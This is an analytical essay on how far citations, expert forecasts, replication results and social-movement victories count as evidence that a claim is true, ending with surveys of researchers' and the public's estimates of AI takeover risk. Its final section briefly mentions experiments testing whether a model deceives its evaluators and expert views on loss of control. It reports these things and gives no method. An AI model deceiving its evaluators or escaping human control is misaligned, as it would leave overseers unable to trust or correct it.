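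Citations are a crude measure of acceptance, because scientists also cite papers they disagree with. Ioannidis found that contradicted and weakened trials had collected about as many citations as the others. Yet by 2005 no practice guideline recommended any of the contradicted treatments, so guideline writers had changed their minds even though the citation counts didn't reflect it.

Many famous results also never get a proper check. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* repeated the analysis for later years and found that only 24 of 89 highly cited studies had a replication that met its criteria.

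### Citations in psychology and economics

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, the best-known study of citations and replication, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three projects that had repeated experiments from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By that test, 40 of the 80 papers replicated. The papers that failed to replicate had on average about 153 more citations each than those that replicated, as of the end of 2019.

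The press release turned this difference between two averages into "153 times more", as Gelman pointed out in a 2024 blog post with the same title as the paper. To convert the difference into a likelihood ratio, we would need to know how many papers in each group passed some threshold of fame. A gap of 153 across 40 papers comes to about 6,000 citations, and citation counts are so uneven that a few highly cited papers that failed to replicate could account for much of that total. The gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*. In the psychology project alone, it was small and not statistically significant, and *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. The evidence therefore points to a ratio near 1 in psychology and perhaps below 1 in the most prestigious general journals.

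A commenter on Gelman's post suspected that the result came from how replicators choose their targets. If they prefer findings that are famous or doubtful, the sample will be misleading. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had tried to avoid this by using only projects with fixed rules for choosing papers, so they left out the Many Labs projects, whose organisers picked the studies themselves.

Failed replications made little difference to citations at first. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read later papers that cited the studies that had failed to replicate, and found that only 12% acknowledged the failure. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied a larger sample of 228 psychology papers and found that citations fell by an average of 14% over the 14 years after a failed replication was published. The papers kept most of their citations, but the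 decline grew with time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data ended between one and four years after the replications came out, which may have been too early to detect the decline.

### What forecasters believed

Forecasts measure belief more directly. In four replication projects, researchers recruited other scientists to predict, before the results were public, which findings would replicate. The forecasters filled in a survey, then traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. The organisers exchanged the forecasters' winnings for money. A final price of 0.70 meant, roughly, that the traders together gave the finding a 70% chance of replicating.

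*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the 103 findings from these projects. In the table, a final price of 0.50 or more counts as a forecast that the finding would replicate.

| Market forecast | Replicated | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will replicate | 47 | 25 | 72 |
| Will fail | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Total | 50 | 53 | 103 |

(In places the paper gives 51 successes and 73 positive forecasts, but its other figures imply 50 and 72.)

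The market approved 47 of the 50 findings that replicated (94%) and 25 of the 53 that failed (47%). The likelihood ratio for approval is therefore:

**(47/50) ÷ (25/53) = 2.0**

The 95% confidence interval is about 1.5 to 2.7. It is probably a little too narrow, because the same people bet on many findings and could make the same mistake on many of them.

Disapproval was much more informative than approval. Market prices predicted failure for 3 of the 50 findings that replicated (6%) and for 28 of the 53 that didn't (53%), a likelihood ratio of 0.11 (0.04 to 0.35). Without the forecasts, a finding had a 49% chance of replicating. Approval raised this to 65%, and disapproval lowered it to 10%.

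The survey results were similar. The average forecast was favourable for 48 of the findings that replicated and 33 of those that failed to, so the likelihood ratio for a favourable forecast was 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9). It was unfavourable for 2 of the findings that replicated and 20 of those that failed to, so the likelihood ratio for an unfavourable forecast was again 0.11.

Part of this lopsidedness comes from traders' optimism. The average market price was 0.63, but only 49% of findings replicated, so many weak findings ended up just above the 0.50 cutoff. A higher cutoff would probably make approval stronger evidence and disapproval weaker evidence. In the economics project, traders gave the 18 findings an average 75% chance of replicating and forecast 11 correctly. Predicting that all 18 would replicate would also have been correct for 11.

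Much of what the forecasters knew was in the original papers, including the p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Gordon and colleagues found that about 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or below replicated (34 of 46), compared with 28% of the rest (16 of 57). The likelihood ratio for a p-value that small is therefore (34/50) ÷ (12/53), or 3.0, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.1.

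Someone who trusted only findings with small p-values would have been right 75 times out of 103, as often as the market. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market whose opening prices were based on p-values alone. The opening prices classified 76% of claims correctly, while the final prices, after the experts had traded, classified 69% correctly. The experts do seem to have known something beyond the p-values, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that prices still predicted replication after adjusting for the original study's statistical power (its chance of detecting a real effect). But a good part of the measured likelihood ratio reflects the ability to read a p-value.

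### The SCORE programme

The largest test so far was SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that published its main results in April 2026. It sampled 3,900 social science papers from 2009 to 2018 and involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 of these papers. It found that 49% of the papers replicated (95% confidence interval 44% to 55%) by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the original direction. About 10% produced a significant result with a different pattern, and the rest showed no clear effect.

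The 164 papers came from a random sample, although the teams could attempt only the studies they had the time, money and skills to repeat. So the 49% is a fair estimate of how often a positive result in a well-known social science journal replicates. It can't provide a likelihood ratio for publication, because that would also require replicating papers the journals had rejected.

SCORE also asked people to forecast the results. One team ran surveys and markets, and another had small groups discuss each claim before giving a probability. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues) checked both methods against 37 replications. Given a random pair of findings, one that replicated and one that failed, either method had about a 76% chance of giving the higher forecast to the one that replicated. The New York Times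 (2026) reported that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time when their forecasts were compared with 132 replications.

If half of all findings replicate, the likelihood ratio for approval by experts who are right 75% of the time is at least 2. It is 2 if they approve every finding that replicates and half of those that fail. It is 75/25, or 3, if they wrongly approve and wrongly reject findings equally often, and it can be higher still if they approve fewer findings. SCORE's result is therefore consistent with the pooled market data and may be somewhat better.

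Other evidence from the programme is less encouraging. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, reports a median correlation of only 0.23 between replication results and various human and machine predictions. For other possible signs of credibility, the median absolute correlation was 0.08.

Forecasters also had limited success with famous findings. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, tested classic studies of social psychology and decision-making with a median of 1,039 citations. Sixteen of the 28 replicated (57%), while market prices had implied that 70% would. Prices correlated with the results at 0.43, but with so few studies the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. SCORE replicated 49% of its psychology papers, so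 the classics may have done slightly better than ordinary papers, but 28 studies are too few to establish a difference that small.

Automated forecasts have improved but remain uneven. The three systems built for SCORE did not predict replications consistently, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The centre, a non-profit organisation that coordinated the replications, then held a public competition. In its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, claims in the top fifth of a model's ratings replicated 61% of the time, compared with 46% for all 41 claims. Those percentages imply that a place in the top fifth had a likelihood ratio of (61/39) ÷ (46/54), or 1.8. The same calculation for the second round, which had 130 claims, gives 2.9.

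### Why attention and belief give different ratios

Scientists supply both citations and considered approval, but citations have a likelihood ratio of about 1 or less, while considered approval has one of about 2. A scientist may cite a paper because it is surprising, started a line of research, or is cited by everyone else, none of which requires deciding whether the result is true. A forecaster has to answer something close to that question, with money at stake. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the papers whose replication the market doubted had more citations, so many scientists were apparently citing results that their colleagues would have bet against.

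Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees accept weaker evidence for more interesting results. This selection can make interesting published results less likely to be true than other published results, even if interest and truth were unrelated among the submissions. For example, a journal might receive 400 papers, 100 of each possible type, and accept 200 of them.

| Type of paper | Submitted | Accepted |
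|---|---|---|
| Interesting and true | 100 | 100 |
| Interesting and false | 100 | 50 |
| Dull and true | 100 | 50 |
| Dull and false | 100 | 0 |

Half of the true submissions are interesting, and so are half of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Among the accepted papers, 100 of the 150 true ones (67%) and all 50 of the false ones are interesting, so the ratio falls to 0.67. Readers who see only the journal would learn to distrust interesting papers, although the editors' standards created the link between interest and error.

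Serra-Garcia and Gneezy admit that their data can't test this explanation. One of Gelman's commenters offered a simpler one, that extreme results are more often flukes and also attract more attention, whatever the referees do. Under either explanation, the number of people talking about a claim is poor evidence for it. Mazur's comparison of heavily publicised and ordinary health warnings also gave a ratio of about 1.

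### How far to trust the replications

These ratios all depend on treating a failed replication as a sign that the finding was false. Carol Ting, whose letter prompted Gelman's post, objected to this assumption in the citation study. A true finding can fail to replicate by chance, or because the new study differed from the old one in a way that mattered. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was.

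Success isn't proof either. If the original experiment had a misleading measure, a faithful copy will have it too.

The share of papers that replicated also depended heavily on the test, ranging from 29% to 75% across the 13 measures of success that Tyner and colleagues applied. The lowest figure came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error, which counts an effect as a failure if it is real but much smaller than first reported. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. Many findings probably fall between success and failure, since the median effect in the replications was less than half the original size.

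*Comment on 'Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science'* went further, arguing that the 2015 psychology project, which contributed 40 of the 103 findings in the pooled market data, had made three major statistical errors and that its results were compatible with nearly every original finding being reproducible. That criticism is harder to apply to SCORE, whose replications typically had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. They would still have missed some real effects that were much smaller.

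Correcting for true findings that failed to replicate would probably raise the market's likelihood ratio only slightly. Two of the four projects had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. If all four had missed one true finding in ten, about 6 of the 53 findings that failed to replicate would be true. Even if the market had approved all six, the ratio would rise only from 2.0 to 2.3. It would reach 10 only if about 22 of the 25 approved findings that failed to replicate were true.

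### From published findings to fringe ideas

Every finding in these studies had already passed peer review, so the measured likelihood ratios describe only a second filter. Nobody has measured how much more likely true findings are than false ones to be published, but if they were five times as likely, and the market's approval then had a ratio of 2, publication and approval together would have a ratio of 10. Referees also remove the claims that are easiest to reject, so experts might do better on an unfiltered set.

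Most of the findings were never fringe either, and psychologists had not spent years rejecting them. The forecasters had only the original paper and the replication plan to go on, whereas experts who accept a fringe idea have often seen new evidence, as geologists had when they accepted continental drift. Acceptance based on such evidence should have a higher likelihood ratio than the forecasters' bets, which were made before the replication results were known. If experts change their minds without new evidence, the market's ratio of 2 is a more realistic guide.

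Researchers do test formerly fringe ideas directly, but this can take a long time. In 1976 archaeologists discovered a camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago. Many colleagues resisted the claim for two decades because they thought people had reached the Americas later, but most then accepted it. The New York Times reports that the first independent team to repeat the work concluded in March 2026 that people had lived there between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute this, and the question isn't settled yet.

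Claims about the future are harder still. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports little evidence that 39 researchers could forecast the results of testing 22 new hypotheses. The sample was small, and other surveys have had more success with new experiments, but the paper notes that these forecasters had no earlier study, and so no original p-value, to guide them. People judging the AI takeover claim don't have one either, and nobody can repeat the event to test their forecasts. Researchers can replicate some of the experiments cited in support of the claim, such as tests of whether a model deceives its evaluators, but a successful replication would confirm only the model's behaviour in the test and leave open what more capable systems would do.

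Some of the results should still carry over. Expert approval of a claim without new evidence is probably a modest signal, perhaps enough to move a 2% chance to 4% or a 10% chance to 18%. Experts also tend to be too generous, since the forecasters in both the pooled data and the study of classics overestimated the success rate by about 13 percentage points.

The findings that the market rejected may be the most useful for judging fringe ideas, because their replication rate comes closest to a base rate for claims that experts doubt. Traders expected 31 findings to fail, and 3 of those (10%) replicated, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 25%. All 31 had appeared in respectable journals with some data behind them, so the rate is probably lower for ideas that never got that far.

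## What the success of social movements measures

Success in the replication studies meant that an effect appeared again in new data, but for an idea taken up by a social movement, it means that an opponent gave way. Amenta et al. (2010) define political movements as people and organisations that lack power and try to change society through the state by mobilising ordinary citizens for sustained action. Historians can usually find out who recognised such a movement and what it won. Researchers on movements have seldom tried to answer the separate question of whether its members were right about the facts.

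### Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known study of movement success is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by the sociologist William Gamson. He drew 53 organisations at random from the hundreds that had challenged an established power in the United States between 1800 and 1945, as Abigail Fuller explains in a textbook chapter, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*. Random selection avoids hindsight sampling, although it could not include groups that left no record. *The outcomes of social movements*, a literature review (Giugni 1994), reports that trade unions made up a large part of the sample.

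Gamson measured success in two ways. The first was whether the group's opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. Gamson called this acceptance, but "recognition" is clearer here, because an employer can bargain with a union while disagreeing with everything its leaders say. The second was whether the people the group spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or soon after. Together, these measures give four possible outcomes.

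| | New advantages | No new advantages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | 20 (full response) | 5 (co-optation) | 25 |
| Not recognised | 6 (preemption) | 22 (collapse) | 28 |
| Total | 26 | 27 | 53 |

Fuller reports that 31 of the groups (58%) won recognition, new advantages or both. Of these, 26 (49% of the sample) won new advantages. The other five won only recognition, which Gamson's scheme still counts as a form of success.

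The scheme can also be hard to apply. Fuller describes the Townsend Movement, which from 1934 demanded $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over. Congress never adopted the plan, but the campaign influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave old people some of what they wanted.

Gamson did not record whether each group's factual claims were true, so the study can't provide a likelihood ratio. Suppose that 30 of the groups had a true premise and 23 had a false one. If 15 of the 30 and 11 of the 23 won new advantages, the ratio is (15/30) ÷ (11/23), or about 1.0. If instead 20 of the 30 and 6 of the 23 did, the ratio is about 2.6. Both cases match Gamson's total of 26 winners.

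The totals limit the likelihood ratio only if few groups had true premises. If only 5 of the 53 groups had a true premise, and all 5 won, then 21 of the 48 groups with false premises (44%) must also have won, and the ratio could be at most 2.3 (100% / 44%). If half the groups had true premises, the totals set no useful limit. True premises may well have been common, since a union that complains about a twelve-hour workday, for example, is usually right about how long its members work.

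Gamson found that groups did better when they had a single issue, a centralised organisation and no internal splits, and that groups willing to use force or other disruptive tactics did better than average. He published the complete data, and other sociologists soon reanalysed them. In *The success of protest groups*, Steedly and Foley (1979) tested many such features together and explained most of the variation in success. Groups that tried to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, and groups with many strong allies tended to succeed. Violence added little to the prediction. Mirowsky and Ross (1981), as summarised by Giugni, concluded that factors a group controls mattered more than outside support or circumstances, and that its beliefs, goals and organisation mattered most. These analyses did not separate true beliefs from false ones, and a belief can help a group win without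 being true.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone had already reanalysed the same data in 1980 and reached a nearly opposite conclusion, that organisation and tactics had no effect and success depended on broad national crises. If Goldstone is right, a crisis might help sound and unsound causes alike to succeed. But a crisis can also be evidence for a cause. When banks collapse, people who had warned about them gain influence partly because the collapse showed they were right.

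### Movements among scientists

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treat a new school of thought as a movement in which scientists pursue a research programme against resistance from colleagues. The movement succeeds by gaining prestige and a stable place in institutions, such as university posts and journals. They propose four conditions, the first for a movement to emerge and the other three for it to succeed.

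| Condition | How the truth of the idea could matter |
|---|---|
| Prominent scholars are unhappy with the dominant approach | They may have noticed evidence against it, or may simply resent its leaders |
| Members can get jobs, money and prestige | Funders may pay for good results, or for results they like |
| Members have places to meet and recruit, such as laboratories and conferences | A fruitful idea attracts students, but so does a charismatic teacher |
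| Members present the idea in terms that matter to their colleagues | Good evidence persuades colleagues, but so does flattering their existing concerns |

None of the four requires the idea to be true, partly because many sociologists of science follow a methodological rule that David Bloor set out in 1976, which is to explain the acceptance of true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. The rule stops historians from treating "because it was true" as a full explanation of why people believed something. But if a sociological theory leaves out truth because of this rule, the omission is no evidence that truth makes no difference. Finding out would require comparing true and false ideas that had similar resources and supporters.

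Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post about Frickel and Gross's theory, describes science as a mixture of rational thought and social influence, which are often hard to separate. In the case of continental drift, the US Navy paid for much of the ocean research of the 1950s and 1960s. In the theory's terms, that money was a resource that helped the movement. But it paid for surveys of the sea floor, which could have produced evidence against the hypothesis, whereas spending on a congress or a pamphlet would not have put the hypothesis at that risk.

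### Premises and demands

A movement's demand depends on a factual premise about a problem and a prediction that the proposed measure would reduce it. It also depends on values, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the measure is worth its drawbacks. An assessor should therefore judge the premise, the demand and the movement's success separately.

**Eugenics.** Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They were right that heredity influences many human traits, but leading American eugenicists also falsely taught that a single inherited defect caused most "feeble-mindedness". Officials applied that label to intellectual disability and often to poverty or sexual behaviour they disliked.

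Their prediction failed even on their own theory. Suppose that a single recessive gene did cause the condition, so that only people with two copies had it, and that 1% of the population were affected. One in ten copies of the gene would then be the harmful version, and nine-tenths of the harmful copies would be in healthy carriers, whom nobody proposed to sterilise. If *q* is the harmful share of copies and no affected person ever has children, the share after *n* generations is:

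***q* ÷ (1 + *nq*)**

If *q* starts at 0.1, the affected share of the population (*q*²) falls from 1% to 0.83% after one generation and takes 22 generations to reach 0.1%. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917.

The eugenics movement succeeded even though the single-gene theory was wrong. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other states followed. The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927 by eight votes to one, and American authorities eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people. Prominent biologists also supported eugenics for much of this period, so it had won acceptance among experts as well as governments. Someone who objects that forced sterilisation violates people's rights would still object if the single-gene theory had been correct.

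**Temperance.** American temperance campaigners had a much better premise. Heavy drinking does cause liver disease, violence and poverty, and researchers have since found that it also causes several cancers. But campaigners also exaggerated. By about 1901 every state required schools to teach the dangers of alcohol, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union approved textbooks that overstated the harm from small amounts.

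The temperance movement's largest demand was national prohibition, which came into force in January 1920 and ended in December 1933. Someone scoring the movement would have recorded a major victory in 1925 and a major defeat in 1935, even though alcohol was equally bad for the liver in both years.

New medical evidence had little to do with the victory. The Anti-Saloon League, the movement's most effective organisation, supported any candidate of either party who would vote its way, which fits Gamson's finding about single-issue groups. The federal income tax of 1913 made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes, and the war with Germany turned opinion against brewers, many of whom had German names. The prediction that prohibition would reduce drinking was partly right. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell at first to about 30% of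 its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. A person can accept everything the campaigners said about liver disease and still reject their demand, on the grounds that the reduction in drinking did not justify the crime and the loss of liberty.

**Opposition to nuclear power.** Campaigners against nuclear power were right that a reactor could suffer a catastrophic accident. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl and the resulting radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer. The broader premise that nuclear power is more dangerous than the alternatives is false when the alternative is coal, which has killed far more people per unit of electricity through air pollution. The case for closing reactors therefore looks weaker where coal would replace them, though campaigners also cited radioactive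 waste and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Kolb's *Protest and Opportunity* compares the anti-nuclear movement's success in 18 industrialised countries. For the years before the Chernobyl accident, it measures success by the percentage of planned nuclear capacity that each country never built. The movement failed in some countries, but Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway had abandoned nuclear energy before the accident. Kolb criticises most earlier comparisons for using four countries or fewer, nearly always drawn from France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, and so neglecting countries where campaigners had prevented any reactors from being built. Some scholars doubt that the protests caused the cutbacks, and a country can also drop a reactor because it costs too much.

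### Whether the likelihood ratio is close to 1

Three well-known movements can't provide a likelihood ratio, especially since all three won major victories. They show that a government can adopt a cause whose central premise is false, and that a movement whose premise is largely true can win and then lose. A stronger claim would be that a movement's chance of winning is almost the same whether its premise is true or false, which would make the likelihood ratio close to 1.

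Much of the research on movements suggests the same. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), experts ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, and the ability to mobilise quickly after outside events as the most important organisational factor. People with false beliefs can do both. Similarly, Mazur found that extra publicity was equally common for true and false health warnings.

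A movement's outcome can also vary widely while its cause stays the same. The campaigners Kolb studied made much the same case about the dangers of reactors in countries where they won and in countries where they lost. After the protests of 1960, some cities in the American South desegregated their lunch counters while others resisted, though the moral case against segregation was equally good in both. Biggs and Andrews (2015) examine this difference in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* and argue that protest brings change by threatening established interests and winning the support of bystanders.

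These comparisons show that factors other than truth strongly affect whether a movement succeeds. They can't show that truth doesn't matter, because the cases within each comparison share the same premise, so there are no false premises to compare with the true ones.

The main counterargument is that a true premise helps a movement get the resources that sociologists credit for its success. If the harm is real, accidents keep happening, researchers who look for the harm find it, and experts join. An analysis such as Steedly and Foley's would then credit the movement's allies, even though some of them joined because of the evidence. Apollo Surveys provides a possible example. Of the experts it asked, 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change, but only 30% thought so for issues with high awareness and low support,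 such as opposition to vaccination. The question distinguished the issues by public support, but scientific evidence is presumably one reason the support differs.

Even so, an advantage in winning allies shrinks on its way to becoming an advantage in winning. Suppose that 60% of movements with true premises attract strong allies, compared with 30% of those with false premises. Suppose also that 70% of movements with strong allies succeed, compared with 30% of the rest. Then:

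- true premise: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% succeed
- false premise: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42% succeed

The likelihood ratio is 54/42, or about 1.3, even though a true premise doubled the chance of strong allies. If every movement with a true premise had strong allies and no other movement did, the ratio would still be only 70/30, or 2.3. It could be much higher only if a true premise also raised the chance of success in some other way, or if allies affected success more than they do in this example.

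Truth may matter more for keeping a victory than for winning it. Campaigners against cigarettes persuaded about fifteen American states to ban their sale between the 1890s and the early 1920s, mostly on moral grounds and with little good evidence about disease. They were right that smoking was harmful but could not prove it, and by 1927 all of those states had repealed their bans. After epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s and the US Surgeon General endorsed the finding in 1964, later campaigners won restrictions that have mostly lasted. Eugenics, by contrast, lost much of its scientific support because of better genetics and the example of Nazi Germany. Neither history is a clean test, because American attitudes to personal liberty, race and regulation changed over the same decades.

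A reasonable guess is that a recent political victory has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2. A ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability that a premise is true from 2% to 2.6%. A victory that has survived long scrutiny by well-informed opponents probably has a higher ratio, but nobody has measured either ratio.

### Data that would settle it

A researcher could start by judging whether each group's premise was true and adding those judgments to Gamson's data, but 53 groups are too few for a precise estimate. If the result were the even split described earlier, with 15 of 30 and 11 of 23 groups winning, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates would run from about 0.6 to 1.8. A researcher would need about 160 independent cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 30%, a ratio of 1.5.

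Amenta et al. (2009) have a much larger list of more than 1,200 American movement organisations that appeared in the New York Times. But those organisations belong to only 34 families, such as the labour movement, and organisations within a family tend to share premises and to win or lose together. For a study of whether movements' premises were true, the list may therefore provide little more than 34 independent cases. Morris Zelditch raised the same problem with Gamson's sample, where one group's success could depend on another's. Adding countries doesn't help much, since Kolb's 18 national movements shared most of their premises.

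A list of organisations that appeared in a national newspaper also leaves out causes that never received such coverage. *Movement Emergence and Success* describes 20 communities facing risky energy projects, where existing theories predicted considerable protest. Only one produced an opposition movement, and 24 of the 28 protests took place there. If true premises were twice as likely as false ones to produce a movement, and the resulting movements were 1.3 times as likely to win, the likelihood ratio from idea to victory would be 2.6, but a researcher who studied only existing movements would find a ratio of 1.3.

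A better sample would start from something closer to raw complaints, such as every petition a legislature received in certain years. Researchers would set aside the petitions that rested only on values, write down the factual premise of each of the others, and give the premises to judges who did not know which petitioners had succeeded. Such judges should be easy to find, because hardly anyone remembers how most petitions turned out.

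The researchers would then record success after, say, 10, 25 and 50 years. If success depends only on resources and allies, and truth doesn't help attract them, the ratio should stay near 1. If evidence gradually persuades people, the ratio should rise over time. It should rise sooner among specialists than among legislators, so the researchers would record the two groups separately. In the 1930s, for example, several American states were still sterilising people under laws whose genetic basis many geneticists had already rejected.

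## Where people have placed the AI takeover claim

AI researchers, the public and official bodies have accepted different versions of the AI takeover claim. A person who gives takeover a 5% chance might count as a believer in one survey and a sceptic in another.

### What AI researchers accept

In the best-known survey, most AI researchers treated extinction as unlikely but possible. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

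Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more willing to take part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies to several criticisms of its method in its *FAQ*. Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four wordings. The median was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth. The wording therefore made little difference, but comparing wordings can't correct for a bias in who took part. Such a bias can be large, since people who came to a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, on a slightly altered version of one of these questions.

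A University College London survey gives a different impression. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, and takes this as a corrective to talk of extinction. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment. But even the most common answer, malicious use, came up in only 10.6%. A researcher can also give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here, so the two surveys are compatible.

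Experts who were allowed to name three worries also gave widely varying answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the most common choice for 2025–2030 was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%.

The most recent probabilities are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting other events) estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers for two possible futures. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

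| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These probabilities differ from the probability of takeover, because a terrorist could cause such a catastrophe by using AI to design a plague, without any AI taking control, and an AI system could take control without killing anyone. The experts aren't generally pessimistic about AI. A few weeks earlier, 57.5% of them had predicted that its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

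Some people who build AI systems give much higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% and named no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People call such estimates "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some use the term for extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so averaging the numbers would mix answers to different questions.

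*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the question from the 2023 survey. Almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. The models were trained on human writing, including a great deal about this debate, so their agreement probably adds little evidence beyond the human opinions it reflects.

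*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI systems. A researcher could favour this because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, without believing the takeover claim.

Official and semi-official documents have been more cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, though they broadly agreed in 2025 that the AI systems of the time weren't capable of it. It also cites a statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories did not have to give a probability.

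The claim is no longer fringe among AI researchers, since most of them neither reject nor ignore it. They give it a chance of a few per cent.

### Concern and belief among the public

Americans' answers depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports another poll from that month, in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

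Concern is a poor measure of belief. One person might be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction because the outcome would be so terrible. Another might say "very concerned" only about things they expect to happen.

A few pollsters have asked about likelihood directly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. In it, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. If we take those answers literally, the public is far more pessimistic than the researchers.

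Another result suggests they shouldn't be. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that any technology would end the human race, only 41% said they were. AI is a technology, so nearly everyone who expects it to destroy humanity should be among that 41%. The two surveys used different samples at different times, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean something short of extinction. But many respondents probably don't have a settled opinion and answer according to what the question brings to mind.

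Political loyalties seem to matter as well. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups could see AI improve enormously over those years. If that evidence had been the main influence, both should have become more worried, unless they heard very different accounts of it.

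People who are concerned about AI aren't necessarily thinking of takeover, either. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. So the 73% doesn't measure how many Americans accept the AI takeover claim.

### The dispute of 2010

People were arguing over the AI takeover claim's reference class when hardly anyone outside a few online forums had heard of the claim. In 2010 taw, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recommended taking an outside view of the "singularity", the idea that AI will improve itself and rapidly transform the world. An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case itself. taw placed the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and put that class's success rate at 0%.

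Even if taw counted correctly, a record of no successes doesn't rule out success. If 100 independent beliefs of this kind had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The usual objection to the count was that farming and industry each did bring a new world. This only partly answers taw, whose class contains beliefs about the future rather than the changes themselves, so a proper counterexample needs someone who saw the change coming. History may well contain many false prophecies of a new world and several new worlds that almost nobody predicted. In that case, taw was right about prophets but had shown little about how often the world is transformed.

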